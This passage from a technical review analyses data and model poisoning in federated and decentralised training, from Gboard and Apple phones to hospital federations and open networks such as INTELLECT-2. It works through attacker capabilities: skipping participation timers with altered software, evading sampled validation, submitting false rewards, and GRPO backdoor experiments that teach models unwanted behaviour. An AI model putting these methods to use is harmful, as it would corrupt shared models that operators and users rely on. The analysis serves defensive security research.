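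Daly and colleagues give similar limits for a longer English run, which took 8,616 rounds over 85 days with a timer of six days. In the first 5,000 rounds, a phone could take part at most eight times and at least 561 rounds apart. Even a phone that the server chose at every opportunity would have missed more than 99.8% of those rounds.

If the Japanese run also used a six-day timer, such a phone could have joined seven rounds in 38 days. That is about 13 times the 0.55 rounds expected under uniform selection, or about six times the expected number if the pool was 17.8 million. A group with 0.1% of the phones could then have made up between 0.6% and 1.3% of the average cohort. In this respect, availability is more useful to an attacker than large cohorts, because it increases the attacker's share of the updates as well as the number of rounds its phones join. These figures are upper limits,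 because they assume the server chose each of the attacker's phones as soon as its timer ran out.

The timer is a weaker limit on an attacker who controls the phone's software, because it runs on the phone. Xu and colleagues restrict their privacy guarantee to "well-behaved clients". The server also has little chance of noticing a phone that comes back too early. According to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023), each phone sends a token for attestation, a cryptographic check that the device and its software are genuine. The token doesn't identify the phone, and the training service doesn't store it. If altered software could get past that check, it could ignore both the timer and the suggested return times.

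The random draw would then be the main limit. If 30,000 phones were connected and each round had 300 places, as in the 2019 system, a phone that offered to train every time would get into about 1 in 100 rounds. If 20,000 were connected and the server selected 6,500, the phone would get into about 1 in 3. The numbers of connected phones are only illustrative, but large cohorts would help this attacker too.

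### Training after the upload

Most of these calculations change with Google's newer system, in which phones upload encrypted training data once and all the rounds run afterwards in trusted execution environments. In the Japanese run on this system, Google collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days, then trained, again with 3,000 rounds and a cohort of 6,500. Later uploads could not enter that run.

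The training program has all the uploads before it starts, so it can plan which ones to use in each round. It uses every upload once before it returns to the first. For the English model, Google had 11.8 million uploads, enough for about 1,820 rounds of 6,500 without repeating any. In 5,000 rounds of training, the program used each phone's data in at most three rounds, spaced at least 1,822 rounds apart.

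| | Earlier system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Phones' contributions to the Japanese model | 8.5 million phones | 17.8 million uploads |
| Participation cap over 5,000 rounds (English) | 8 | 3 |
| Minimum separation (English) | 561 rounds | 1,822 rounds |
| Where training on a phone's data happens | On the phone | On Google's servers |
| Last chance to change the data | Before each round the phone joins | Before the upload |
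| Does the phone receive the model during training? | Yes, when selected | No |

Once a phone has uploaded its data, being always plugged in gives it no advantage here. The program used all 17.8 million uploads in the Japanese run, and Daly and colleagues describe participation as unbiased across them. An attacker can still get poison into every round. If the program spreads uploads at random over the 3,000 rounds, the attacker again needs about 0.17% of them, or 30,000, for a 95% chance of reaching every round.

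If a person typed misleading sentences into one phone, that phone is more likely to take part under the new system. Under the earlier system's uniform selection, it had a 58% chance of never taking part. Now its data will enter at least one round if the phone uploads them in time. The average upload in the Japanese run was used in 1.1 rounds, twice the 0.55 expected under the earlier system.

During the run, the attacker can no longer change the poison or fit it to the model. The phones also no longer compute updates, so an attacker who controls a phone can choose what data to upload but can't send a falsified update.

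An attacker can still read the training program in advance and rehearse the training on its own data. Google publishes its rules for processing the data in a public log so that outsiders can verify the privacy guarantee, and a phone checks that they are there before it uploads anything. Those rules include the training program, although Google can keep some settings private and supply them when the program runs. The attacker in *Witches' Brew* was in a similar position, knowing the model's architecture and testing the poison on a stand-in model.

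An attacker can still revise the attack between training runs, as with any model that a company retrains regularly. The keys that decrypt the uploads expire, and Daly and colleagues give 30 days as an example. If Google spent six of those days collecting data, the program would have 24 days to finish. A later model would need new uploads. If Google retrains a model every few months, an attacker could revise the attack a few times a year instead of in every round.

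Google moved to this system recently. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* describes how Google used the same approach in 2025 to find words that people type but Gboard's dictionary lacks. In December 2025, *How to DP-fy Your Data* still described analytics as the main production use and model training as a promising next step. By September 2026, Daly and colleagues reported that the training system was in production for Gboard.

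Daly and colleagues discuss the Japanese and English language models in detail. In a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group, an English model from the new system matched the existing one on typing speed and how often people changed its suggestions. The new model took three weeks to train instead of two months. Google has also used the original form of federated learning for emoji suggestions, smart text selection and suggested replies, but Daly and colleagues don't say that those models have moved to the new system.

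So far, Google has used the new system for models of up to 10 million parameters, which is large enough for the keyboard models that Xu and colleagues trained (2.4 to 6.4 million). Much larger models may need graphics processors inside the trusted execution environments and faster communication between the machines. The protection also depends on the hardware, which has known security weaknesses, but exploiting them would mean attacking Google's servers rather than compromising phones.

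### Apple lets the phone make the draw

*Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (Paulik, Seigel and colleagues, 2021) describes similar entry conditions for Apple's system. A phone must be plugged in, idle and on an unmetered network, and it must pass attestation. Its owner must also have joined Apple's data collection programme, whereas Google lets people opt out.

The main difference is that Apple's system has the phone make the random choice. Apple's server publishes a list of tasks, each with a sampling rate. The phone downloads the list, uses those rates to pick at most one suitable task per application, and carries it out. Apple closes a task when enough results have arrived or its time is up, and ignores any later results.

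For unaltered phones, this works much like a draw on the server. If the sampling rate is 1%, a phone that checks the list 100 times will take part about once on average. But an attacker could alter a phone's software to skip the draw and accept the task every time, which would give that phone 100 times the normal chance. The phone could also reply before the task closes. As with Google's timer, the limit would then depend on whether attestation detects the altered software.

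Public information about Apple's current system is limited. Daly and colleagues say that Apple's system led to models for Siri's speech recognition and the QuickType keyboard, but they cite the 2021 paper. *Momentum Approximation in Asynchronous Private Federated Learning* (2024), by Apple researchers, studies training without fixed rounds but doesn't show that Apple has deployed it.

### Training without rounds

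In asynchronous federated learning, each client downloads the latest model, trains on it and sends its update when ready, and the server doesn't wait for a whole cohort to finish. In fully asynchronous versions, the server changes the model after every update. More commonly, it collects updates in a buffer and changes the model when the buffer is full or after a set time, which some papers call semi-asynchronous. To poison every round of this kind, an attacker would have to get an update into every buffer.

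A faster client can take part more often if the system lets clients start again as soon as they finish. Suppose such a system has ten clients. Nine need ten minutes to train and the tenth needs one. In ten minutes, the fast client sends ten updates and the other nine send one each, so one client supplies more than half of the updates. *FedRAW* (2026) warns of this problem in buffered systems, where clients that return often can take up places repeatedly and crowd out slower ones. An attacker could send updates very quickly by falsifying them instead of training honestly.

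Pang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *PoiSAFL* that the gap between fast and slow clients is largest when the server applies each update separately, and that buffering the updates narrows it. A slow compromised client therefore has more influence in a buffered system. Their attack also controls how often the malicious clients take part. But their preliminary experiments used only 60 clients, so the same ones kept returning. A system with millions of phones can replace each phone that finishes with a different one.

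Meta's Papaya system trained a next-word model on a population of nearly 100 million Android phones (Huba, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021). In several of the tests, 1,300 phones trained at the same time. In the fastest setting, the server changed the model after every 100 updates. When a phone finished or failed, the server immediately assigned another available phone to the task. Each phone also kept a record of its past participation to help make selection fair.

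They then checked whether this favoured fast phones, using training without over-selection as the unbiased standard. The distribution of training times among participating phones never differed from that standard by more than about 0.1 percentage points. When the server instead ran ordinary rounds and discarded the slowest phones, the largest difference was 6.6 points, so the ordinary rounds favoured fast phones in this system. The test compared the speeds of participating phones and didn't count how often any one phone returned. Frequent returns would have been unlikely, since a comparison based on a million updates used at most about 1% of the population.

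These measurements describe phones that follow the limits on how often they train. Papaya keeps the record of past participation on the phone, so altered software might be able to erase it and offer to train again immediately. The phone would still have to compete with all the other available phones for a place.

Small buffers also make it harder for an attacker to take part in every change to the model. With 0.1% of phones compromised and 100 updates in each buffer, fewer than 10% of the changes would include a compromised phone, compared with nearly all the rounds in a system with cohorts of 6,500. But asynchronous training changes the model much more often. With 2,300 phones training at once, Papaya changed the model about 30 times as often asynchronously as it did with ordinary rounds. As before, the attacker's average share of the updates is 0.1% in both cases.

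Asynchronous training also affects how an attacker fits an update to the model, because the server keeps changing the model while a phone trains. With 1,300 phones training and a change after every 100 updates, the model changes about 13 times during the average phone's training. An attacker who takes that long fits the update to a model about 13 versions out of date, and Papaya adjusts each update's weight according to the age of its starting model. An attacker who replies almost immediately avoids most of this delay.

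Papaya also uses a trusted execution environment, but only to help combine updates without revealing them individually. Phones still receive the current model and compute their own updates, so this hardware doesn't limit an attacker the way Google's newer system does.

It is unclear how much of this Meta still uses. Its recent publications, such as *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* by Srinivas, Cormode and colleagues, are mainly about analytics. In *Scaling Federated Systems at Meta*, Aketi and Srinivas (2025) describe an analytics system for billions of devices and a faster simulator for federated learning. They mention internal uses of federated technology, but don't say whether any of these involve training models asynchronously on people's phones.

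## Where does every participant take part in every round?

Hospitals and banks can take part in every round, unlike phones. So can strangers' computers in some open networks that train language models over the internet, as long as they keep up with the work. An attacker in these settings can therefore join every round without extra effort. Whether the attacker can also revise the poison and fit it to the model depends on the software and the organisers' checks.

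### Why hospitals and banks join every round

Organisations join every round because there are few of them and each holds data that the others lack. Leaving out one of twenty hospitals removes all of its patients' data from that round, perhaps including the only scans from a particular type of machine, whereas leaving one phone out of a cohort of 6,500 makes almost no difference. Organisations can also keep a computer running for weeks, so the server doesn't have to choose among whichever machines are free.

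*Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati, Baid and colleagues, 2022) describes training a model to outline glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, on MRI scans. Forty-nine sites trained the model on their own patients' scans, and one extra node held public scans from 16 other sites. In every round, each site trained for one epoch and sent an update to a server at the University of Pennsylvania, which combined all the updates by federated averaging. The organisers stopped after 73 rounds because they had seen no meaningful change since round 42.

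Poisoned scans at one of those sites would have been used in all 73 training rounds. In the English Gboard run, a phone could join at most eight of the first 5,000 rounds.

A site's share of each round is also much larger than a phone's. The 49 sites held 5,493 cases, or about 112 each, and an average site had about 2% of the weight. The four largest held roughly a third of all the data, so they averaged about 8% of the weight each.

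Differences in size can be much greater than that. *The Federated Tumor Segmentation and Classification (FeTS++) Challenge* (Tang, Pitarch-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset from 26 institutions, which each contributed between 4 and 542 training cases. If the server weights updates by the amount of data, the largest institution counts for about 135 times as much as the smallest, so an attacker would gain far more from breaking into one large cancer centre than into several small clinics.

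The same dataset is an extreme case of how much honest updates can differ. Sixteen of the institutions have only glioma cases and two have only cases of meningioma, a different kind of brain tumour. An honest update from a meningioma-only site may be very different from the others, and a rule such as Multi-Krum might discard it.

### Wrong labels in every round

The glioblastoma project also accidentally trained on bad data in every round. Site 48 contributed 46 cases, about 0.8% of the total, and some of its tumour outlines were wrong. The organisers found the problem only after training.

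The organisers had given every site a written protocol with examples of common mistakes, held live training sessions and supplied software that prepared the scans in the same way everywhere and could produce draft outlines for expert neuroradiologists to correct. During training, they monitored how well the shared model did on scans that each site had set aside for testing. They noticed mistakes in time to fix them when the overall score clearly dropped, but they found Site 48's only later, when they looked for sites with unusually low scores.

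The shared model still improved steadily, and Pati and colleagues think Site 48 was too small to do much harm. In the earlier one-number model, a client with 10% of the weight moved the final result by 0.4, and one with 0.8% would move it by about 0.03. But nobody knows how much better the tumour model would have been without the bad outlines. Honest mistakes are also a mild test of poisoning, because nobody chose them to cause damage.

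A deliberate attacker could also avoid the check that exposed Site 48. In that check, each site tests the shared model on its own scans and reports the score. A model with a backdoor would still score well on ordinary scans, and someone who controlled the site's software could report any score.

Checking the labels centrally would be more reliable, but it requires access to the scans. In *The MICCAI Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) Challenge 2024*, Linardos, Pati and colleagues (2025) describe this process for a public collection of brain scans. One person outlined each tumour, and one of two senior neuroradiologists then approved the outline or sent it back. In a real federation, the scans stay at the hospital, so the hospital's own staff have to check the labels.

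### Real federations, simulations and systems in use

The glioblastoma project was a real federation, but it was a research study that produced one set of models. Pati and colleagues mention two smaller federations, one of 5 sites that classified breast images and one of 20 sites that predicted how much oxygen COVID-19 patients would need.

Some projects that sound similar are simulations. Daly and colleagues cite Linardos and colleagues' work as a system for training on hospital records, and a bank project as a system for detecting fraud, but neither project's paper describes organisations training together on their own live data.

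Full participation is a common choice in cross-silo training, but the method doesn't require it. Linardos and colleagues ran a competition on a single computer, with 1,251 public cases divided by hospital into 23 simulated sites. They asked six teams to find better ways to combine the updates. The teams could also choose which sites took part in each round, and the scoring rewarded speed. The newer competition that Tang and colleagues describe also runs in a simulator.

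*Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (Roth, Tickoo and colleagues, 2026) describes the bank project. FLARE is NVIDIA's software for federated learning. Researchers from NVIDIA, three large banks and a security company simulated five banks with 200,000 invented payments each and trained a small fraud detector for 20 rounds. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the shared model scored 0.903, compared with an average of 0.643 for models that each bank trained alone and 0.925 for a model trained on all the data in one place.

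All five simulated banks were the same size, so each had a fifth of the weight in every round. Most of the learning happened in the first three to five rounds, with little improvement after the tenth. An attacker with a new idea in round 15 would have had only a few rounds left to use it.

The results also suggest why one bank's data could matter more than its share of the payments. Each bank saw only some types of fraud, and the shared model learned to detect types that a given bank had never seen. This is the main benefit of the project, but it makes the banks depend on one another's labels. The first simulated bank had 1,077 fraudulent payments. Relabelling them all as legitimate would change about 0.1% of the million payments in the project but remove about a fifth of the fraud examples. If a type of fraud appeared at only one bank, the other four would have no examples to correct the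 false labels.

Roth and colleagues did not test this, because they assumed every participant was honest. They recommend a trial on real payments, alongside the banks' existing systems, before anyone relies on the method.

*Federated Learning Architecture* (2026), a review, reports that Google Cloud and SWIFT, the international payments network, developed a federated system to prevent fraud in cross-border payments. The review doesn't establish that banks now use the system for real decisions. Evidence of routine use is much stronger for phone keyboards than for these groups of organisations.

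### Can the members trust one another?

Members of a cross-silo project have good reasons not to poison the model. They know who the others are, and the server can usually tell which member sent which update unless secure aggregation hides it. A bank that sabotaged a shared model could face legal action and lose its partners, and it would damage a model it wanted to use. Professional staff run the software, and there are few enough machines to inspect each one.

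The glioblastoma project relied heavily on trust of this kind. Sites identified one another through personal contact, a review board at each site approved the use of its data, and security officers interviewed the organisers and could read the project's source code. Connections were encrypted, and the server combined the updates inside a trusted execution environment. Pati and colleagues considered these measures sufficient for a network of trusted sites.

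Most of these measures, however, protect the hospitals from the project and do little to stop a hospital from poisoning the model. The server's secure hardware keeps updates confidential and proves that the server combines them correctly, but it can't show that a hospital computed its update from genuine data.

Contracts also restrain institutions more than the people who have access to their computers. An employee could change labels without the employer's knowledge. An intruder who took over the training machine would have all three powers, since they would receive the global model in every round and could send back any update. In the glioblastoma project, 88% of the sites that answered a survey used a dedicated workstation for this work, so the intruder might need to control only one machine.

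An attacker can pollute a data source without access to the training machine. A bank's customers create its payment records, so a fraudulent payment that the bank fails to detect may enter the training data as legitimate. The fraudster can make new payments but can't see the model in training. In the glioblastoma project, the draft outlines came from three existing models built into the shared software. Experts were supposed to correct the drafts, but a fault planted in one of those models could have reached many sites at once.

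The argument that a member would only harm itself is also weaker for a backdoor, because the member that planted it would know which inputs to avoid and could still use the model normally.

Knowing who the participants are makes a deliberate attack by a member less likely and helps investigators afterwards, but it doesn't reduce what an insider or intruder can do during training. The damage an attack would cause is less clear, because Pati and colleagues report no deliberate attack, and Shejwalkar and colleagues found data poisoning ineffective in simulated cross-silo training.

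### Proving which program each site runs

Organisers can make updates harder to falsify by asking each site to prove which training program it runs. OpenFL, Intel's software for federated learning, can run the training at each site inside a trusted execution environment. As Daly and colleagues explain, the server can then check the program before accepting an update. The design also aims to stop sites from copying the model.

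*A performance analysis of VM-based Trusted Execution Environments for Confidential Federated Learning* (Casella, 2025) measures how much hardware protection slows training, using one server and three sites for 100 rounds. Training took about twice as long with Intel's older protection and at most 1.5 times as long with a newer version.

The newer version is faster partly because it protects a whole virtual machine instead of a single application. The organisers therefore also have to trust the virtual machine's operating system and its administrators. An attacker who works inside the hospital may be one of those administrators. Casella measured only speed and did not test any attacks.

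If the protection holds, an attacker can't invent an update, but the approved program will still train on whatever scans and labels the site gives it. An insider could change the labels between rounds unless the program locks the dataset at the start. Hiding the model's weights inside the protected environment would make it harder for the insider to tailor those changes to the current model.

### Networks that strangers can join

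Cross-silo projects start with a list of members, but open training networks let people contribute computing power without first identifying themselves. The organisers of these networks can't rely on reputation or a contract, so they have to check the work itself.

*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter language model that such a network trained from scratch over ordinary internet connections. Anyone could take part without permission, and participants could come and go during the run. Each participant trained the model for several steps on its own machine, then sent the resulting change in compressed form. This change, called a "pseudo-gradient", is much like an update in federated learning.

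A participant needs a recent copy of the model to compute an honest pseudo-gradient. An attacker would therefore have the copy it needs for fitting, and because it sends updates, it could try model poisoning as well as data poisoning. The network used a system called Gauntlet to validate contributions and reward participants. Because the training happens on strangers' machines, Gauntlet has to evaluate the results without observing the training itself.

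Some open networks also use money to encourage honest work. Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network, had 128 active subnets in March 2026, each devoted to one kind of AI task. According to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026), a subnet has at most 256 participants. "Miners" do the work, and "validators" score it. Together, the miners receive 41% of the subnet's new currency, and the validators receive another 41%. Both shares are divided according to the scores, and the subnet's owner receives the remaining 18%.

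Payment discourages lazy work, because a bad score costs money. It is less useful against an attacker whose work scores well on everything the validators test, since that attacker would be paid while planting a backdoor. Each participant in a full subnet holds one of only 256 places, about 0.4%, and one person may be able to hold several undetected if the network doesn't check identities.

### When outside workers write the training data

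Prime Intellect, an American company, used strangers' computers differently, to improve an existing language model with 32 billion parameters through reinforcement learning (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-2*). In this kind of training, the model answers problems, a program marks the answers, and training makes the better answers more likely. The improved model, also called INTELLECT-2, was trained on 285,000 mathematics and coding problems.

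Generating the answers took about 4.5 times as much computation as training on them. The company therefore left the generation to outside workers and kept the training on its own trusted machines. Each training step used 4,096 answers, 16 for each of 256 problems. A worker downloaded the model, checked with the server which step needed more answers, used the model to generate some and uploaded them. The company's machines then trained on the answers and sent out a new model.

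The 62 gigabytes of model files took an average of 14 minutes to reach the workers. Training continued during the transfer, so the workers generated answers with a model that was at least two steps old. In tests by Jaghouar and colleagues, a delay of up to four steps did not harm training. An attacker could probably tolerate a similar delay, since the model changes only a little in a few steps.

An outside worker of this kind nearly has all three powers. It can contribute to step after step, it writes new training data each time, and it has an almost current copy of the model. But the company computes the updates itself, so the worker can only poison the data.

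Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2* announcement invited anyone to contribute without permission, and consumer graphics cards were enough for some of the work. The company still controlled admission, because a new worker's software checked its hardware, registered it on a public ledger and then waited for an invitation from the company's server.

Once the worker had joined, a formula selected its problems using the worker's address, the step number and the number of answers the worker had already submitted. Validators could repeat the calculation and reject answers to any other problem, so the worker could not choose which problems to answer.

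The validators also checked that the worker had used the right model. While writing an answer, the worker recorded a compressed trace of the model's internal calculations. A validator could run the finished answer through its own copy of the model and compare the traces, which was up to 100 times faster than writing the answer. The validators also checked for words that the model was unlikely to have chosen and for answers that stopped too soon. A worker whose submission failed was "slashed", which normally means losing a deposit, and removed from the network.

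To save time, the validators checked only a random sample of the submissions. This works better against persistent attackers than against occasional ones. If the validators check one submission in ten and recognise every poisoned one they check, an attacker who submits a single poisoned file has a 90% chance of escaping detection. That chance falls to 12% after 20 poisoned files and to about 1% after 44. Poisoning every step would therefore be risky if the checks can recognise the poison.

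Most of these checks target workers who cheat to save effort, such as by using a smaller model or picking easy problems, rather than workers who intend sabotage. The programs that tested coding answers ran on the workers' own machines, and the listed checks required reported rewards only to fall within set limits, not to be correct. A worker might therefore have been able to submit a genuine answer with a false reward.

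### Experiments on poisoning shared answers

Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, tested what malicious workers could do in a more open design. Two of the three work at Gensyn, a company that develops decentralised training. Their experiments had no trusted trainer. Four participants, one of them malicious, each trained a copy of the model and shared their answers.

The training method was GRPO, which INTELLECT-2 also used in a modified form. The model answers the same problem several times, and each answer gets a reward $r_i$, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The method then calculates how much better the answer is than the rest of its group:

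$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely.

For example, if 3 of 12 answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets a value of about 1.73. If 9 of the 12 are correct, each correct answer gets only about 0.58. Because correct answers count for more when they are rare, a malicious participant who already knows the solution has the most influence on problems that the honest participants usually get wrong.

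The weakness is that one value applies to the whole answer, so if an answer reaches the right result but contains something harmful along the way, training reinforces both. Blagoev and colleagues used this weakness to teach the honest participants' models four kinds of unwanted behaviour. They also tested two defences. The first, a likelihood check, rejected answers containing any word outside the model's 50 most likely choices at that point. The second asked a separate language model to judge each answer.

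| Unwanted behaviour | Result without a defence | With the likelihood check | With the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding an irrelevant phrase to mathematics answers | Almost 100% success within about 40 steps | Prevented | Prevented |
| Claiming that 2 + 2 = 5 | About 90% success | Not prevented | Worked until about step 50, then faded |
| Loading outside code that an attacker might control | Just over 50% success | Prevented | Prevented |
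| Writing needlessly long answers | Length more than doubled | Not prevented | Not prevented |

The likelihood check missed the false sum because "5" was still among the model's 50 most likely choices. It could not stop the long answers because the model itself had written them. The judge couldn't stop them either, since they were correct. The judge also rejected about a quarter of the good solutions that Blagoev and colleagues took from a standard set of mathematics problems.

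These experiments used small models, mostly with 1.5 billion parameters, and a malicious share of 25%. When all participants answered the same problems, adding the irrelevant phrase stopped working at very low malicious shares. The false sum hardly weakened when each participant chose its own problems, because the attacker then wrote every answer to each problem it chose. However, the attackers did not try to evade the defences, so a determined attacker might do better than the last two columns suggest.

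INTELLECT-2 had some protection against these attacks. Its workers could not pick problems that suited a false sum. It also asked for answers of a set length and deducted 0.0003 from the reward for each token above or below that length. An answer 4,000 tokens too long would lose 1.2 points, more than the 1 point it could earn for being correct. But workers reported values of $A_i$ as well as rewards, which suggests that one worker wrote a whole group of answers. In the experiments, that arrangement gave more influence to an attacker with a small share.

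The likelihood check works only when all participants have the same model. Some networks let participants train different models, and those networks would need a judge or another method. If everyone has the same model and the software gives exactly repeatable results, a validator could instead recreate each answer and reject any that differed. Blagoev and colleagues expect this to be a much stronger defence, but they did not build it.

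In November 2025, they knew of a few test deployments of decentralised reinforcement learning but none that was active and paid its participants. Prime Intellect trained its next large model differently, on up to 512 high-end graphics processors with the fast connections typical of a data centre (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-3*). Prime Intellect's headlines up to June 2026 show no new training run on strangers' computers after SYNTHETIC-2, a collaborative project from mid-2025 that produced four million examples of reasoning. *Covenant-72B* shows that open training continued elsewhere in 2026, but with participants sending updates instead of answers.

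### The three powers in each kind of deployment

The table compares what one compromised participant can do in each kind of deployment. The entries for phones describe an attacker who controls the software as well as the data.

| Deployment | Is poison present in every round? | Can the attacker revise it during training? | Can the attacker fit it to the current model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones that compute their own updates | No, only when the server selects the phone | Yes, between the rounds it joins | Yes, when selected |
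| Phones that upload data once (Google's 2026 system) | No, only when the program uses the upload | No | No |
| Hospitals or banks with ordinary training software | Yes | Yes, for an insider or intruder | Yes, the site receives the model every round |
| Hospitals or banks that prove which program they run | Yes | Yes, unless the program fixes the dataset | Only through the data, and less easily if the weights are hidden |
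| An outsider who pollutes a hospital's or bank's data | Yes, once the data enter the training set | Only if the organisation adds new data | Not directly |
| Open training with shared updates (*Covenant-72B*) | While the participant stays and Gauntlet accepts its work | Yes, within the same limit | Yes, within the same limit |
| Outside workers who write answers (INTELLECT-2) | In each step that uses the worker's answers | Yes, but only for assigned problems and within the checks | Yes, to a model at least two steps old and within the checks |
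| Shared answers without defences (Blagoev and colleagues' experiments) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

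## What must an attacker control to change its data between rounds?

Anyone with a phone can change the data it will train on next, just by typing or tapping something different. An attacker must break into the phone to see the model during training, and must control the training software or convincingly imitate it to falsify an update.

### From typing to fake phones

In Google's earlier system, each app keeps its own store of training examples on the phone. Bonawitz and colleagues give the example of a database that records which suggestions an app showed and whether the user accepted them. Apple's system can learn app suggestions in a similar way. When someone opens an app, the phone can save the circumstances along with the app's name as the label, or correct answer. Someone who wanted phones to suggest a particular shopping app could therefore keep opening it. This user supplies both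 the examples and their labels and can change them every day, but can add only what the app would normally record. The user can see the released model's suggestions but not the model during training.

A content farm does the same thing on a larger scale, with people or scripts operating many genuine phones. Bonawitz and colleagues mentioned content farms on uncompromised phones as a possible concern but did not address them.

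Malware could write to the stored examples directly, adding thousands at once, including combinations of input and label that ordinary use would never produce. The phone's owner might not notice. Bonawitz and colleagues recommend that apps encrypt their stored data for this reason. Apple's store stays encrypted after a restart until the owner first unlocks the phone, which protects a stolen phone that is switched off but does less against malware on a phone in use. *Towards Poisoning of Federated Support Vector Machines with Data* considers access to the stored data much easier to get than access to the learning process. A virus can corrupt the dataset while the genuine software still does the training.

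According to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, an attacker with root access, meaning full control of the phone's operating system, can also inspect everything the server sends in the rounds the phone joins, including the model. Tailoring the phone's data to that model is still awkward because, in Google's earlier design, training starts automatically once the phone has the model. The attacker would have to compute new examples and insert them before the software fetches the stored ones. The phone would not use examples inserted too late until the server next selects it, perhaps hundreds of rounds later.

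With root access, the attacker can also alter the training software and send any update, which is model poisoning, but the update must still arrive by the server's deadline. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that some published attacks need extra computation, which makes a compromised phone more likely to report late. Other attacks use the honest clients' updates to design the false one. The paper calls this impractical because the attacker would have to wait for the slowest of those clients before starting.

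A fake client is a program that imitates a phone, and one computer could run many of them. If the server accepts a fake client, it sends the client the current model and includes whatever the client returns in the average. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that real systems keep fake clients out. They argue that an operator facing millions of fake accounts should improve its security checks before deploying federated learning.

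### Stored examples expire

An attacker may have to keep adding the same poisoned data because the device may not keep it. Paulik and colleagues describe three ways an app can limit what it keeps in Apple's data store. It can save only a random sample of interactions, delete each record after a set number of days, or overwrite the oldest record when the store is full. Google leaves the choice to each app, but Bonawitz and colleagues recommend limiting the total size and setting an expiry date.

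The longer English Gboard run took 85 days. If the keyboard app deleted examples after 30 days, sentences typed just before the run started would have been gone for most of it. To keep them on the phone throughout, an attacker would have had to type them three times, about a month apart.

A size limit can remove poisoned examples sooner. If the store holds 1,000 examples and the owner's typing adds 100 a day, new examples will replace the poisoned ones within ten days. On a phone used only for the attack, the poisoned examples would stay until they expired. Random sampling makes the attacker type more, because an app that saves one interaction in ten will keep about five copies of a sentence typed 50 times. Malware that writes directly to the store might avoid the sampling, but the app could still delete the malware's examples on schedule.

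In a long training run on phones, an attacker usually needs repeated access to keep poisoned data in place. An attacker who can return to renew the poison can also change it. Someone who borrowed the phone for one evening can do neither a month later. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of poisoning once at the start "may quickly fade away". A simulation that poisons a phone's data once and leaves it there for the whole run makes static poisoning look easier than it would be. The assumption that the data doesn't change suits hospitals better, because they often train on the same scans throughout.

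### What attestation can block

Google wants phones to take part anonymously, so it can't ask their owners to log in. Like Apple, it relies instead on attestation, which checks that the phone and the app are genuine. Bonawitz and colleagues say this gives "some protection" against poisoning through compromised devices. A phone in a content farm would pass, because it is a genuine phone running the genuine app, and attestation does not check what anyone types.

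| The attacker's access | What it can change | Does it see the model in training? | Can attestation of the device and app block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use, including content farms | Examples that normal use produces | No | No |
| Malware that reaches the stored examples | Any stored example | No | Only if the malware leaves signs that the check covers |
| Root access, used to read memory and change data | Any stored example | Yes, when the server selects the phone | Yes, if it detects the root access |
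| Altered training software | The update itself | Yes, when the server selects the phone | Yes, if it detects the alteration |
| Fake client | The update itself | Yes, when the server selects it | Yes, unless the attacker can forge or borrow a genuine phone's proof |

A check made when the phone connects also can't show what happens afterwards. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*, extend attestation to the training itself. They designed their system, Sentinel, for equipment such as military sensors and drones. A recorder in a trusted execution environment on the device logs the order in which the training program runs its steps and monitors the model's weights, gradients and loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce). Sentinel also makes the training settings and the loaded dataset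 read-only before training begins.

At the end of the round, the device signs the log together with its update and a one-time code from the server. The code prevents the device from reusing an honest report from an earlier round. The server then checks that the program ran the expected steps and that each value follows from the ones before it, and discards the update if either check fails.

In tests with 100 simulated clients over 30 rounds, the attacks either redirected the training program to malicious code or replaced the honest update with a false one. The backdoors worked on 8% to 71% of test inputs with plain averaging and no attestation, but never worked with Sentinel. On small Raspberry Pi computers, the recorder made training 9% to 20% slower and increased memory use by less than 1%.

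These results are good evidence that Sentinel protects against falsified updates, but not much evidence about false data. Even the attacks that Zhang and colleagues call "data-only" replaced the update rather than mislabelling examples before the program loaded them. Locking the dataset prevents changes during a round, but an attacker could alter the stored examples before the next round, and the program would train on them as normal. Sentinel also does not directly defend against physical attacks, such as those through a device's sensors.

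### Eight kinds of attacker

Shejwalkar and colleagues use three distinctions to classify attackers who want to lower a model's overall accuracy: whether the attacker falsifies updates or only poisons data, whether it sees the global model, and whether it poisons once before training or repeatedly and adaptively. They assume that every attacker can read honest data only on the clients it has compromised. They consider two of the eight possible combinations practical.

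| What the attacker can do | Does it see the model? | Timing | Shejwalkar and colleagues' view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison data | No | Static | Practical |
| Poison data | No | Adaptive | Impractical, because it can't adapt to a model it can't see |
| Poison data | Yes | Static | Unreasonable, because it could falsify updates instead |
| Poison data | Yes | Adaptive | Unreasonable, for the same reason |
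| Falsify updates | No | Static | Invalid, because control of the device reveals the model |
| Falsify updates | No | Adaptive | Invalid, for the same reason |
| Falsify updates | Yes | Static | Unreasonable, because adapting would make the attack stronger |
| Falsify updates | Yes | Adaptive | Practical |

If this argument is right, no attacker has a reason to poison data adaptively, because one who can't see the model has nothing to adapt to, and one who can see it must have broken into the device and would do more damage by falsifying updates. The argument usefully challenges research that assumes an attacker has every power at once, but both of its claims have gaps.

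The first half treats changing the data and fitting it to the current model as one ability. The classification therefore has no separate category for an attacker who changes the data without fitting it to the model, such as one who types new sentences to match the news or because the latest release no longer suggests a phrase.

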